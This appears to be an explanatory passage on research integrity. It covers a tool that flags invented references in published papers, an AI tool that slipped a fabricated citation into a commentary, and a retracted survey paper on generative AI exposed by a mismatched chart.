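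In an interview with Lin (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz says the system is 91 per cent accurate. This presumably means that about nine in ten flagged references were invented, because a 9 per cent error rate over all 97 million references would produce nearly nine million mistakes. An editor would still need to check each flag, but a quick search is usually enough. Publishers had not corrected or retracted 98.4 per cent of the affected papers. Topaz wants journals to run such checks before peer review, partly because an AI tool once added an invented reference to a commentary Topaz was writing. Topaz missed it when checking the references, but the journal's editor noticed it.

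A small inconsistency can also lead people to a more serious problem. In 2026 Sandra Grinschgl, a researcher at the University of Bern, noticed that the bars in a paper's chart didn't match their labels. The paper, on generative AI and confidence at work, reported a survey of 1,923 people. Grinschgl and two colleagues then raised further concerns, and the journal retracted the paper after its author refused to share the data with the editors. The mismatch didn't show that the survey data were wrong, but it gave people a reason to ask for the data.
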